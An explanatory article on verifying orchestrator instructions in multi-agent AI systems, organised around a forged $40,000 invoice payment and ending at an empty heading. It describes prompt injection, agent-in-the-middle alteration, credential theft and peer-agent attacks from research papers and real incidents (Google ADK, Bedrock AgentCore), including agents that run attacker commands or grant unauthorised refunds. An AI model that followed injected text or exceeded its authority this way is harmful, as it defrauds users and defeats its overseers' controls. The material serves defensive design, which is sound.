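# Verifying Orchestrator Instructions in Multi-Agent AI Systems with Possibly Compromised Members

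## What does it mean to verify an orchestrator's instruction?

Many AI systems now divide their work among several agents. An agent is a language model running in a loop with tools that let it act, for example by opening files, sending email, running code or moving money. One agent, the orchestrator, splits up the user's request and sends instructions to other agents, called subagents, which may hand parts of their own tasks to agents further down. Verifying an orchestrator's instruction means establishing, at the receiving end, that the orchestrator sent it and had the right to do so, and that it still matches what the user asked for.

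A subagent receives its instructions as text, which doesn't prove who wrote it. Dalugoda (2026) observes that an agent far down the delegation chain has no standard way to tell a delegated instruction from one an attacker has inserted. The paper, *HDP*, proposes recording a person's approval as it passes from agent to agent. Verification becomes harder when an attacker controls or steers a member of the system, possibly the orchestrator itself.

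### Agents, harnesses and delegation trees

A language model only produces text, and software called the harness turns that text into action. Google Cloud's *What is an agent harness?* describes a cycle in which the harness sends the user's request to the model, runs any command it recognises in the reply, adds the result to the conversation and sends the whole conversation back, until the model has answered the request. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, defines the harness similarly. The harness also holds the keys and passwords that the tools need, and it can check whether an agent has permission for a tool call before running it. An instruction can therefore be checked in two places. The model can read it and decide whether to comply, or the harness can test it in code, which persuasive wording does not affect.

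One example is the multi-agent feature that OpenAI offers in beta with GPT-6.2 Astra and several other models. The first agent, named /root, can create subagents, whose names are paths, such as /root/reviewer and, one level below, /root/reviewer/tester. This branching structure is called a delegation tree. The platform gives the agents six actions for coordinating. spawn_agent creates a subagent and sets its first task, followup_task assigns more work, and send_message leaves a message for an existing agent. The other three wait for agents, interrupt them and list them. OpenAI sets no fixed limit on the depth of the tree or the total number of subagents, but by default only three are active at once.

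All agents in such a tree have the same tools. If the application offers a payment tool, the agent that reads invoices has it too, and an attacker who steers that agent doesn't need to deceive any other. The application can still refuse a call to a tool its developer has defined, because the application itself runs those calls. In Anthropic's kit for building agents, by contrast, a developer can restrict a subagent to named tools, though a subagent with no such list gets every tool available to subagents. Restricting tools shifts the risk to the messages between agents, because an invoice reader without the payment tool can cause a payment only by getting another agent to make it.

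### What a subagent's model receives

The model inside a subagent receives its standing instructions, its task, tool results and messages from other agents as one sequence of text. OpenAI tells each agent that an incoming message will have a line with the message type, a line with the recipient's task name, a line naming the sender, and then the payload. The platform also keeps a structured record of every message, with separate author and recipient fields that application code can read, but the model sees the sender's name as text on a line. An invoice containing a line that names /root as the sender can give the model the same words, unless the surrounding software marks or escapes them.

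Some harnesses escape text that imitates their control markup. In recent versions of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the harness scans a subagent's final report before the parent agent reads it. It inserts a backslash into any imitation of the control tags that only the harness emits, and into lines that mimic the start of a new conversation turn. It never removes or rewords the subagent's text, so a sentence in ordinary English claiming that the orchestrator has approved a new bank account would go through as written.

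Prompt injection is text that an attacker places in a model's input so that the model follows it as an instruction. David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, gives the example of a recruiter who uses a model to score CVs. A candidate hides a sentence in the CV telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the application. Programmers solved a similar problem in databases by making the database engine keep commands and data apart. David C argues that language models may never have an equivalent fix, because a model predicts the next piece of text from all the text so far, without separating instructions from data.

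Developers label the parts of a model's input with tags that mark some text as the user's and some as a tool's output. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) examined the internals of four models of 20 to 120 billion parameters and found that they judge who is speaking largely by the text's style, even when the tag contradicts it. Stating that the following words come from the user also shifts the model's internal representation of who is speaking. So anyone who can get text into the input can write "the orchestrator says", including a supplier who writes an invoice, the owner of a web page and any other agent in the tree.

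A subagent built with Anthropic's kit normally starts without its parent's conversation, and the only content the parent passes to it is a single prompt. A payments subagent told to "pay $40,000" therefore can't compare that instruction with the user's request unless the prompt includes a copy of the request. If the orchestrator supplied the copy, the comparison is only as reliable as the orchestrator, which could have altered the request.

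### The invoice example

Suppose a user asks an orchestrator to pay invoice 118 for $4,000. The orchestrator has a reading agent open the invoice, and the payments agent later receives an instruction to pay $40,000 to a different account. Fraudsters have begun to write instructions for AI agents. *Prompt Injection Goes After the Inbox* (Trent, 2026) describes a campaign that Sublime Security observed on 22 October 2026, in which false invoices for about $88,000 were emailed mostly to financial controllers. The emails also contained an instruction for email-reading agents, made invisible to people by white type one pixel high.

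The bad instruction can reach the payments agent by three routes.

- Forgery. The invoice contains a sentence posing as an order from the orchestrator. The reading agent copies it into its report, the report reaches the payments agent, and the payments agent takes the sentence for a real order. The orchestrator never wrote it.
- Alteration. The orchestrator sends the correct instruction, $4,000 to the supplier's usual account. A relay, meaning any agent, broker or gateway that passes on a message written by another, changes the amount and the account on the way.
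- A misled orchestrator. The invoice states that the supplier has changed banks and that the balance is now $40,000. The orchestrator believes the reading agent's summary and itself orders the larger payment. The instruction is genuine and wrong.

Three properties distinguish these cases. An instruction has authenticity if the party named as its sender did send it and nobody has altered it since. It has authorisation if the sender was entitled to give this instruction, and fidelity if it reflects what the user asked for.

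| | Authenticity | Authorisation | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forgery | Fails: the orchestrator sent no such order | Fails: whoever wrote the invoice may not order payments | Fails |
| Alteration | Fails: the delivered text differs from the text sent | Fails: the orchestrator's authority does not extend to a relay's changes | Fails |
| Misled orchestrator | Holds | Depends on the limits the user set | Fails |

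Fidelity, the property the user cares about, fails in every row. It is also the hardest for a subordinate agent to check, since the payments agent may know nothing about the request beyond what the instruction contains. Authenticity is easier to check, and checking it would stop the forgery and the alteration.

If an instruction is forged, a payments agent that checks only whether orchestrators may order payments will pay, because it applies the rule to the false name on the message. The agent must first check who sent the instruction. If the orchestrator has been misled, the outcome depends on how narrowly the user defined its authority. A general power to pay suppliers would cover the order for $40,000. If the user approved only one payment of $4,000 to one account, the order exceeds the orchestrator's authority, and a payments agent that knows the limit can refuse without detecting the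 deception.

An instruction can also be authentic but unauthorised. The reading agent might, under its own name, ask the payments agent to send the money. The message isn't forged, but an agent whose job is to read invoices has no authority to order payments. Anthropic applies this distinction to messages between separate sessions of Claude Code. The harness labels such a message as coming from another session and not from the user, and the message never counts as the user's consent. If acting on it requires a permission that the receiving session lacks, the user sees the usual request for approval.

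Fidelity can fail without an attacker. If an orchestrator omits the user's condition "only if the goods have arrived", its instruction is authentic but no longer matches what the user meant. *Signed but Not Safe* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes loss, where a summary drops or weakens one of the user's requirements, from tampering, where someone changes it on purpose. The resulting payment may be equally wrong in both cases, but the remedies differ. Requirements that tend to get lost need an explicit, checkable form, while tampering calls for protecting the message itself.

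### How a member becomes compromised

A compromised agent is one whose output an attacker controls or steers. An attacker can do this without a break-in, for example by injecting text into a document that the agent will read. OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes widely used lists of software risks, puts this risk first in its list for agents. That list, *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025), cites the EchoLeak case, in which hidden prompts made an office assistant leak data. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) describes how one compromised subagent can pass malicious instructions to agents that trust it until the whole network is affected.

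An attacker may instead steal a key or another credential. The attacker can then send messages in the agent's name without tampering with the agent, which may keep working normally.

Tools and relays can be hostile too. Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open protocol for access to tools and data, and Chu notes that an agent cannot tell a malicious MCP server from a legitimate one. Relays include the API routers that many developers place between an agent and its model provider, often to manage keys or reduce costs. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) explains that a router ends the client's encrypted connection and opens a new one to the provider, so the router holds the whole exchange in plain text. If the router changes a tool call, the agent executes the changed version. *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?*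 (2026) cites a study by Liu and colleagues that found malicious routers in use that could manipulate tool calls or steal secrets.

In the invoice example, the payments agent could receive a correct instruction and its model could produce a correct call for $4,000, but a router could still change the figure to $40,000 on the way back to the agent. Checking the instruction would not catch the change, because it happened afterward. The system also has to compare the call with the instruction.

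Finally, an attacker can alter the software itself: a plugin, a component the agent loads while running, or the harness. Altering the harness is the worst of these because it holds the keys and carries out the checks. Chen and colleagues assume a trustworthy harness in their experiments and exclude a compromised one from their threat model.

An agent fooled by an invoice differs from one whose harness the attacker has altered. David C compares the fooled agent to a "confused deputy", the security term for a program that an outsider tricks into using its privileges on the outsider's behalf. The fooled agent's harness still runs the original code, rejects messages that fail a check and enforces limits on tools, so the attacker can get only what the model can be persuaded to do through text. An agent with an altered harness can skip its checks, sign false statements and report $4,000 to one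 member and $40,000 to another, which is known as equivocation. Distributed computing theory, from the Byzantine generals problem onwards, covers both cases by assuming that a faulty member may do anything.

The payments agent often cannot tell which of the two it faces. Asking the orchestrator to confirm the order helps against a forger, provided the question reaches the real orchestrator. It helps much less when the orchestrator is misled, because the orchestrator still has the false claim about the new bank account in its input and will probably confirm the order. The difference matters more for where to put a limit. A cap on payments in the orchestrator's harness restrains a misled orchestrator. If the attacker has rewritten that harness, the cap has to be somewhere else, such as in the payments agent's harness or at the bank.

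### What a digital signature establishes

A digital signature lets a receiver check which key signed a message and whether the message has changed since. The signer generates a pair of keys, keeps the private key *sk* and hands out the public key *pk*. To sign a message *m*, the signer computes a short value *s* = Sign(*sk*, *m*), which depends on the exact bytes of the message. Anyone with the public key can run Verify(*pk*, *m*, *s*), which accepts only if the signature matches both the message and the key. If a relay changes $4,000 to $40,000, the check fails. Without the private key, nobody can feasibly produce a valid signature for a new message, even after seeing many signed ones. Dalugoda's protocol uses Ed25519, which has 32-byte public keys and needs no network connection to check a signature. The receiver must know beforehand which public key is the orchestrator's, or an attacker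 could supply their own. Signing and checking belong in the harness. In the design of Chen and colleagues, no model ever sees a private key, so injected text cannot make a model reveal one.

A payments agent whose harness rejects unsigned orders would therefore refuse both the forged instruction and the altered one. The misled orchestrator's order would pass, because its harness signs the $40,000 instruction like any other. An order signed with the orchestrator's stolen private key would also pass, and Dalugoda leaves key theft outside the protocol's attacker model. A replay, which is a genuine old order sent a second time, would pass too unless the signed text ties the order to one occasion.

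Few deployed systems go even this far. Agent2Agent (A2A), an open protocol for messages between agents, allows signatures on the cards agents use to describe themselves, but Chen and colleagues point out that it defines no integrity fields for the messages. Dalugoda cites the 2025 AI Agent Index, a survey of 30 deployed agent systems, in which only ChatGPT Agent signed its requests cryptographically.

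## What happens when agents do not check who gives the instruction?

When no software checks where an instruction came from, whether it is followed depends on the receiving agent's model. *The Dark Side of LLMs* (Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 models in this position. Each model ran as an agent that could enter commands on a computer, and the goal was to make it install a program that gives an attacker remote control of the machine. When the command came from another agent, every model ran it at least once.

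### Commands from another agent

The models included OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet and Opus, Google's Gemini 2.0 and 2.5, and open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen, Mistral and DeepSeek families. The researchers delivered the command in three ways. In direct injection, the user gave it to the agent. In the poisoned-document test, the researchers hid it in a file that the agent retrieved while answering a harmless question, so the user didn't know about it.

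The peer-agent test used two agents. The first answered questions from documents and could call the second, which had the command-line tool. The first agent read the poisoned document and passed the command on to the second. The second agent's standing instructions included a notice that other agents would invoke it for specific operations and a direction to complete tasks "efficiently and securely".

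This resembles the invoice example, with the question-answering agent in place of the reading agent. The request to the second agent is authentic, because the first agent did send it. The request lacks fidelity, because the user only asked a question. It is unclear whether the first agent was authorised to make the request, because nobody had set a limit on what it could request. Lupinacci and colleagues sum up the models' behaviour as "capability implies permission", meaning that an agent that had the tool to do something did it.

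Two versions of the paper give very different figures.

| Models that ran the command | Direct injection | Poisoned document | Request from a peer agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier version, 17 models | 7 (41.2%) | 9 (52.9%) | 14 (82.4%) |
| Current version, 18 models | 17 (94.4%) | 15 (83.3%) | 18 (100%) |

The two sets of models overlap almost entirely, so the change probably comes mostly from the method. In the current version, the researchers tried six malicious prompts on each model in each setting and counted the model as vulnerable if any of them succeeded. The 100% figure therefore means that every model failed at least once, not that every malicious request succeeds. Success rates for single prompts give a better comparison. The most effective prompt worked in 78% of attempts for poisoned documents and in every attempt for peer requests.

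Lupinacci and colleagues conclude that models apply laxer standards to other agents than to people. The earlier version of their paper supports this better than the current one. In the earlier version, six models, including GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and Claude 4 Opus, refused the command from a user and from a document but ran it for a peer. In the current version, 17 of the 18 models already failed under direct injection, which leaves little room for a difference between users and peers. The earlier tests also had exceptions, since Claude 4 Sonnet refused the command in all three settings and Gemini 2.5 Flash refused it only from a peer.

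At least three models ran the directly injected command in the earlier tests even though they had identified it as malicious in their reasoning. With the most effective prompts for poisoned documents and peer requests, the agents also completed the user's real task every time, so the victims would have noticed little.

The researchers then gave three of the models narrower tools. One tool was meant only for testing whether another computer responds. Direct injection and poisoned documents still worked against it, but no model ran the malicious command for a peer, because the receiving model picked out the computer's address and dropped the rest of the request. All three models did run a peer's command through another tool, which was built around a file-search program that can start other programs. The damage a peer's request can do thus depends heavily on what the tool accepts, and it could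 be large with a payments tool that accepts any amount and any account number.

All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, and their developers have since released several newer generations. The researchers kept the standing instructions short and added no outside safeguards to measure the models' own resistance. The figures are therefore weak evidence of how often an attack would succeed against a current model in a well-defended product. Estimating that rate requires newer measurements, such as those on the MultiAgentDojo benchmark.

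In these experiments, the attacker had to fool the first agent to reach the second. An attacker who controls the channel between them does not need to tamper with either agent. In the agent-in-the-middle attack, which He and colleagues described in 2025, the attacker intercepts messages meant for one agent and replaces them with altered ones, leaving every agent's software and instructions unchanged. This is the alteration route from the invoice example, a failure of authenticity.

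The receiving model has little evidence that a message has been altered. The altered message arrives where a real one would, in the usual format, and an attacker who has read the earlier messages can make it fit the conversation. If the sender had signed the original, checking the signature would reveal the change, whatever the wording.

### One agent triggers another in a Google repository

Security researchers have found similar weaknesses in systems already in use. In *I'll Just Call You* (Lisichkin, 2026), the security company Pillar Security examined the public code repository of Google's Agent Development Kit, a toolkit for building agents. The project's maintainers used agents to help run the repository. Anyone could open a pull request (a proposed change to the code), and a triage agent would read it, label it and post a comment.

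Trusted people could start a more powerful agent by posting a comment addressed to it, and the agent took the rest of the comment as its prompt. The software that launched this agent first checked the commenter's status in the project. But the triage agent posted from an ordinary user account, adk-bot, which had collaborator status. A stranger who could get the triage agent to post the right comment could therefore start the more powerful agent with a prompt the stranger chose.

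Lisichkin tested the idea on a copy of the set-up. The triage agent's model at first ignored the injected text, because its standing instructions were to follow the project's contribution guidelines. It complied once Lisichkin reworded the text to look like a normal step in those guidelines.

The second agent held an access key that could edit issues and pull requests, and no setting limited which commands the agent could run. An attacker could use the key to rewrite a trusted person's comment, post an approval in the automated reviewer's name and remove the request for a human review, so that a malicious change looked as if it had passed inspection. Lisichkin reported this to Google on 2 June 2026. Google replied that a maintainer would still have to merge the change. It hardened the repository but paid no reward because the attack depended on deceiving a person.

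Over the weekend after the initial discovery, the project added two more agents with the same weakness. One analysed issues that outsiders opened, again posting as adk-bot. The other wrote code to fix an issue when a collaborator posted a command. It ran with a long-lived key for the adk-bot account and a Google Cloud credential. Lisichkin recorded an attack that used text in an issue to steal the adk-bot key. It was not clear from public information what permissions that key gave, including whether it allowed direct changes to the main code. The OECD's *AI Agent-to-Agent Attack Exposes Security Flaws in Google's ADK for Python* (2026), an entry in its AI incidents monitor, records that Google deleted the vulnerable workflows and patched the flaws.

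Pillar Security calls this the first practical case of one agent exploiting another in a production system. The weakness existed in a live project, but Lisichkin demonstrated the first attack on a copy. Lisichkin credits the project's remaining safeguards with keeping the repository from being compromised.

The comment that the triage agent used to trigger the second agent was authentic, because it came from adk-bot, as its label stated. A signature by adk-bot would only have confirmed this. Authorisation failed because the launching software looked up the account's status, and the account had far more authority than a triage agent needs. Fidelity also failed, because no maintainer had asked for the work. If the attacker had then rewritten someone's comment, authenticity would have failed too, because a trusted person's name would have appeared above words that person never wrote.

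Lisichkin recommends giving each agent its own narrow identity instead of a human user's account. In the invoice example, the payments agent's harness should be able to identify the reading agent as a reading agent. If the two agents shared the orchestrator's account, the harness could verify the account correctly and still make a payment that the reading agent requested.

### Stolen credentials in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore

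The attack on the Google repository depended on getting one agent to write to another. An attacker with an agent's credentials can skip that step. On 8 October 2026, the security research group Zenity Labs published such an attack, named AgentCorruption, against Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, a platform that Amazon's cloud business, AWS, provides for running AI agents. *AgentCorruption* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that one chat message to a publicly reachable agent was enough to obtain that agent's AWS credentials. Those credentials gave access to every AgentCore agent in the same account and region, including source code, private conversations, memory and stored keys for other services.

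The attack spread so far because of a default role, the set of permissions an agent starts with. ClawBeat's *A single prompt was enough to hijack every AI agent* (2026), an AI-generated summary of a report in The Decoder, describes a role that let one agent read, change and delete all the others. The holder of the credentials could also invoke other agents and alter their long-term memory.

An instruction sent this way is not authentic, because it comes from the attacker and not from the agent whose credentials it carries. A credential check would still accept it, and so would a permission check, because the default role had given every agent power over its neighbours. It also lacked fidelity, because no user had asked for it. Narrower permissions would have limited the damage even after the theft. If the invoice reader's role did not include calling the payments agent, an attacker could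 not use its stolen credentials to order a payment.

An attacker who can write to an agent's memory can misdirect the agent in ways that no check on messages can prevent. Suppose the payments agent keeps each supplier's usual account number in its long-term memory. An attacker who replaces a supplier's number with their own does not need to change the orchestrator's instruction. The payments agent receives a genuine, authorised and accurate order to pay $4,000 to the supplier's usual account, and sends the money to the attacker.

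AWS does not regard the finding as a vulnerability. Cornelißen reports that the first step has been harder since February 2026 and that, according to Zenity, AWS cut back the default role sometime between June and the end of September. In Cornelißen's view, only the first step was new, because a sentence in a chat was now enough. Cloud teams have known the rest of the pattern for years.

### A faithful supervisor and an unauthorised user

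An orchestrator can also cause harm by passing on exactly what its user asked for, if the user had no right to ask for it. Unit 42's *When an Attacker Meets a Group of Agents* describes attacks by researchers at the security company Palo Alto Networks on a demonstration application built with Amazon Bedrock's multi-agent collaboration feature. A supervisor agent directed three others, one each for forecasting energy use, advising on solar panels and reducing peak demand. All the agents ran on Amazon's Nova Premier v1 model. The researchers acted as an ordinary user with access to the chat window.

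The researchers first found out how the application routed requests and which agents worked under the supervisor. The supervisor had instructions not to disclose its tools or agents, but it described their duties in general terms when asked indirectly. The researchers then had it pass a message, unchanged, to the solar panel agent. That agent opened a support ticket granting the attacker a refund and free credits, although its instructions allowed tickets only for solar panel problems that the system could not resolve itself.

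The message was authentic, because the supervisor sent it, and it was faithful in the narrow sense that it matched what the user had asked for. Only authorisation failed, because a customer may report a fault but may not approve their own refund. The solar panel agent would have found nothing wrong if it had verified the supervisor's signature and compared the message with the user's original words, because neither check would have shown what that user was entitled to.

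Unit 42 found no vulnerability in Bedrock itself. The researchers had left its protective features off, and the attacks stopped working once they enabled the built-in filter for prompt attacks. But such a filter examines the text of a request, and the refund was wrong because of who requested it. The same request would have been proper if it had come from a manager with authority over refunds. Unit 42 also recommends strict checks inside the tools themselves, which do not depend on detecting an attack in the text.

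### What frameworks and protocols check

Many developers build multi-agent systems on a framework, which is ready-made code for connecting models, tools and other agents. *Delegation Without Trust* (Dantuluri and Sundi, 2026) examines what three such frameworks and the MCP authorisation rules provide by default. Dantuluri and Sundi required that an agent be unable to exceed the authority someone explicitly delegated to it, even if an attacker controls everything the agent's model writes. They tested for four threats.

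- A confused deputy: injected text leads an agent to misuse authority it really has.
- Token theft: an attacker copies an agent's credential and uses it from somewhere else.
- Privilege escalation: injected text leads an agent to obtain or use permissions that its task does not require.
- A compromised subagent: an attacker takes over a subagent that holds more authority than its task needs.

Dantuluri and Sundi first built a simple system that follows common practice. The main agent receives one broad credential and hands it unchanged to its subagents and tools, and the model decides whether an action is allowed. All four attacks succeeded against this system. LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen did no better in their default configurations. MCP offered partial protection against token theft and none against the other three.

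The paper also derives eight requirements for a well-governed system. LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen meet none of them by default, while MCP meets some.

| Requirement | What it demands | MCP authorisation rules, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Traceable delegation | Cryptographic evidence links each agent's authority to a person's grant | Partly |
| Narrowing | Each delegation can reduce authority but never extend it | No |
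| Bound credentials | A stolen credential does not work for anyone else | Partly |
| Short lifetimes | Credentials expire quickly | Yes |
| Rotation | Keys and secrets change automatically | Partly |
| Revocation | Withdrawn authority soon stops working everywhere | Partly |
| Audit | A tamper-evident log links each privileged action to a chain of delegation | No |
| Enforcement outside the model | Software decides what an agent may do, whatever the model writes | Partly |

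Three of the MCP ratings are doubtful because, in a second comparison, the same paper rates MCP as having no rotation or revocation and as partly providing audit.

Dantuluri and Sundi ran the attack only in LangGraph, using a script in place of the model so that the test measured the framework's controls and not the model's judgement. They inspected the code of CrewAI and AutoGen, and only read the specification of MCP. They work for VotalAI, which sells a product that addresses these gaps. But they also cite a separate analysis of LangChain, LangGraph, LlamaIndex and Stripe's agent toolkit, which found that none of them checks the values in a model's tool call against its permissions by default. In the invoice example, those values are the amount and the account number.

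All three frameworks leave authorisation to the developer, and none is presented as an authorisation system. A developer who assumes the framework handles it ends up with no check at all.

Under MCP's authorisation rules, an agent's software presents a token when it connects to a server that offers tools. The server checks in code that the token is valid and was issued for that server. A payments server can thus establish that the caller holds a valid token. But the rules don't provide a record of the chain of agents behind the call, so the server cannot tell whether an order for $40,000 began with the user, the orchestrator or a line in an invoice.

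Chen and colleagues found no integrity fields for messages in A2A, a protocol for communication between agents. The payments agent could confirm that the orchestrator's signed card is genuine, but the protocol would give it no way to detect that a relay had changed the amount. An encrypted connection does not solve this, because it ends at the next relay. OWASP's list of risks for agents has a separate entry for insecure inter-agent communication, which covers messages that an attacker can intercept, forge or alter because the agents do not authenticate each other or check integrity.

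Developers can add the missing checks themselves. Dantuluri and Sundi wrote a broker, a program of about 160 lines that sits between the agents and their tools. Each time one agent delegates to another, the broker issues a new short-lived token that is limited to the subtask and tied to the receiving agent. It then checks every tool call against the token without consulting a model. In a simulated environment, a compromised subagent with the usual broad credential could perform all 8,100 possible actions, compared with an average of 1.5 when the broker was used. Each check took about 2.6 microseconds, which is negligible compared with a model's response time.

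The broker also withstood 11 attacks on its own design and rejected all 200,000 random and altered tokens the researchers submitted. A stolen token still worked if the attacker could also present the victim's identity credential, so the protection depends on the security of the system that identifies the agents.

The paper lists all four threats as blocked, but the confused deputy is blocked only if the grant is narrow enough. If the payments agent's token doesn't limit the amount or the account, the broker lets the $40,000 order through.

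## Can a model tell who is speaking, or must software check?

Dantuluri and Sundi's broker takes the decision away from the model. Model developers have mostly worked instead on training the model to weigh an instruction by its source. The argument for training is that software can enforce only the rules someone has written down, and many of the requests agents send each other fit no rule. A payments tool can compare an amount with a limit, but it is much harder to write code that decides whether "clean up the supplier records" is housekeeping or an attempt to delete evidence. A model that knows the task may notice the difference. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* argues similarly that as models take more consequential actions, they need judgment for situations their instructions don't cover. Training also gives some protection to applications whose developers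 added no checks.

### Training models to rank instructions

*The Instruction Hierarchy*, published in 2024 by Wallace, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI, describes the best-known method. It ranks the developer's system message first, then the user's messages, then text from tools and web pages. From training examples, the model learned to follow lower-ranked instructions that were consistent with higher-ranked ones and to answer as if conflicting ones weren't there. GPT-3.5 trained this way resisted attacks much better, including types that had not appeared in its training.

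OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave, uses a similar ranking. Root rules, which nobody can override, come first, followed by system messages from OpenAI, developer messages, user messages and guidelines, which are weak defaults. The lowest level, "No Authority", covers "assistant and tool messages; quoted/untrusted text and multimodal data in other messages". The model should ignore instructions in such text unless a higher-ranked instruction gives them authority. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* says the company does not have models choose which instructions to obey based on OpenAI's view of what is good for society, because OpenAI would then be ruling on morality very broadly.

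OpenAI released a new version of its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared it with the old one and found the chain of command "fundamentally unchanged". Under one addition, a model should not get around a restriction by delegating. For example, an orchestrator that may pay no more than $4,000 should not ask a subagent to pay $40,000.

Under the 2025 text, a message's rank depends on its role, which the application sets. If the payments agent's harness delivers the orchestrator's order as a user message, the order has a user's authority, whoever wrote it. If the harness delivers the same order as tool output, the order has no authority unless the developer has told the agent to obey the orchestrator. The model can therefore follow the ranking correctly and still pay a forger, because the harness gave the forged order the wrong role.

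Anthropic's constitution sets out how the company wants Claude to behave. In the January 2026 version, a Claude model that orchestrates subagents acts as their user or as their operator, the role of a business that builds on Claude. The subagents should therefore normally follow its instructions, and the orchestrator should treat what they send back as information, not as commands. If an agent without the authority to approve something passes on an approval, the recipient should treat it as a report that someone approved. A payments agent that follows this rule would not pay just because the reading agent wrote "the orchestrator has approved the new account". It would first look for the orchestrator's approval.

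These documents describe intended behaviour. According to KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), OpenAI still concedes in the October version that its production models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec". One likely reason is that the models Ye and colleagues examined relied heavily on style, which an attacker can imitate, to tell sources apart.

### Marking origin inside the model

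Zhang, Huang and Gu (2026), in *Origin Is All You Need*, tried to remove this dependence on style by giving the model a separate signal of where each piece of text came from. The application attaches one of four labels to every token (a word or part of a word). Ring 0 is the operator's system prompt, ring 1 is the model's own earlier output, ring 2 is the user's input and other trusted content, and ring 3 is untrusted material from outside. Because the application assigns the labels, an attacker who writes the text of a web page cannot choose its label.

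The labels enter the model in two places. The model first adds a learned vector for the ring to the vector that represents each token, multiplied by a learned scale so that later processing doesn't wash the signal out. The second change affects attention, the step in which each token draws information from earlier ones. Ordinarily the model scores each pair of tokens by comparing their contents. Zhang and colleagues add a term that depends only on the two labels:

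*a*(*i*, *j*) = *q*(*i*) · *k*(*j*) / √*d* + *B*(*r*(*i*), *r*(*j*))

Here *q*(*i*) and *k*(*j*) are vectors computed from tokens *i* and *j*, *d* is their dimension, and *r* gives a token's ring. The table *B* starts at zero except where the model's own output or the user's text would attend to ring 3. Those entries start at −δ, a large negative number. The model exponentiates the scores to get attention weights, so the penalty multiplies an untrusted ring 3 token's weight by *e*^−δ relative to the others. With δ = 10, that factor is about 0.00005. Training then adjusts the table.

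Zhang and colleagues retrofitted four open models of 0.36 to 8 billion parameters. They trained each model first on 105,000 ordinary examples so that it could work with the new components, then on 60,200 examples that taught it to ignore ring 3. They compared these models with ones trained using SecAlign, which teaches a model to prefer the proper answer over the hijacked one, and with models given the same training without the origin components. The attack success rate is the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's goal.

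| Attack success rate, Llama 3 8B | Same kind as training | PI-Attack | DataSentinel | Math-Tutor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 32.5% | 21.3% | 24.1% | 17.2% |
| SecAlign | 2.0% | 0.0% | 6.9% | 0.0% |
| Same training, no origin components | 0.8% | 2.3% | 8.6% | 0.3% |
| With origin components | 0.7% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Ordinary training does nearly as well against familiar attacks, and the origin components help mainly against unfamiliar ones. The gap was widest for Mistral 7B, where PI-Attack succeeded 17.8% of the time without the components and 0.03% with them. With the attention term switched off in the finished Llama model, attacks succeeded in 68% to 90% of cases, so most of the protection comes from that term. Two attacks optimised with full access to the model's weights succeeded about half the time against the undefended Llama model and less than 2% of the time against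 the modified one. The modified models' general usefulness stayed close to that of the originals, except for Mistral. An AI judge preferred the modified Mistral's answers to the original's only 42.7% of the time.

The training data make the problem easier than it is in practice. In each attack example, the researchers labelled the injected sentence as ring 3 and left the document around it in ring 2. An application that receives an invoice does not know which sentences were injected, so it must put the whole invoice in ring 3. The design then suppresses the legitimate content too, and the reading agent would have trouble finding the amount due. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this suppression and suggest more rings, or milder suppression combined with a detector.

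Messages between agents are harder to label. The reading agent is trusted, but its report contains some of the supplier's words. If the payments agent's harness labels the report as ring 2, it gives the supplier's text the authority of a user. If it labels everything from other agents as ring 3, it also suppresses the orchestrator's real order. The harness must identify the sender of each message before choosing a label, so marking origin inside the model still depends on software.

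### Separating speech, approval and action

Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Who Speaks, Who Authorizes, Who Acts?*, distinguish between delivering a message, approving an action and executing it. Their example is a $100 expense claim that nobody has approved. One agent may pass on a statement that the claim is approved but have no right to sign that statement, while another may ask the payment tool to pay but have no right to approve the claim.

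They describe a system with three structures. The communication graph records who can send messages to whom. The authorisation hypergraph lists, for each protected action, the groups of signers who can approve it together. (An edge in a hypergraph can join any number of points, so one edge can represent a whole group.) The execution graph records which agents can request which actions, and whether the tool checks a proof first. In the invoice example, the reading agent may be able to write to the payments agent, which puts it in the communication graph, but it is not a signer in the authorisation hypergraph.

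A proof *π* is a bundle of signed statements supporting an action *x*. The tool accepts it according to a fixed formula:

Verify(*x*, *π*) = 1 if Bind(*x*, *π*) and Fresh(*π*) hold and some approved group *Q* lies within *S*(*π*); otherwise 0.

Bind tests whether the statements concern this action and this object, Fresh tests whether they are recent enough, and *S*(*π*) is the set of different signers whose signatures are genuine, so a signer who signs twice counts once. The formula doesn't depend on a model's judgement, and the tool doesn't rely on a prose description of the proof.

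The authority cut measures how many signers an attacker must control to get a false claim past this check. It equals the size of the smallest approved group:

*κ*(*x*) = min |*Q*|, taken over all groups *Q* that may approve *x*.

If the orchestrator alone can approve a payment, the cut is one, so an attacker needs to steal only one key. If any two of three signers must approve, the groups are {A, B}, {A, C} and {B, C}, and the cut is two. A rule that names two particular signers also has a cut of two, but no payment can be approved when either of them is unavailable. The cut is the size of the smallest group, so an exception can lower it. If signer A may also approve urgent payments alone, the cut for urgent payments falls to one.

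The number is meaningful only if each signer controls its own key, nobody shares or forges a key, and honest signers do not sign false claims they have no support for. Three agents whose keys sit in the same harness do not count as three signers, because whoever takes over the harness gets all the keys. The tool must also check every protected action, because the cut does not apply to payments that can be made another way.

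### What models do with identity labels

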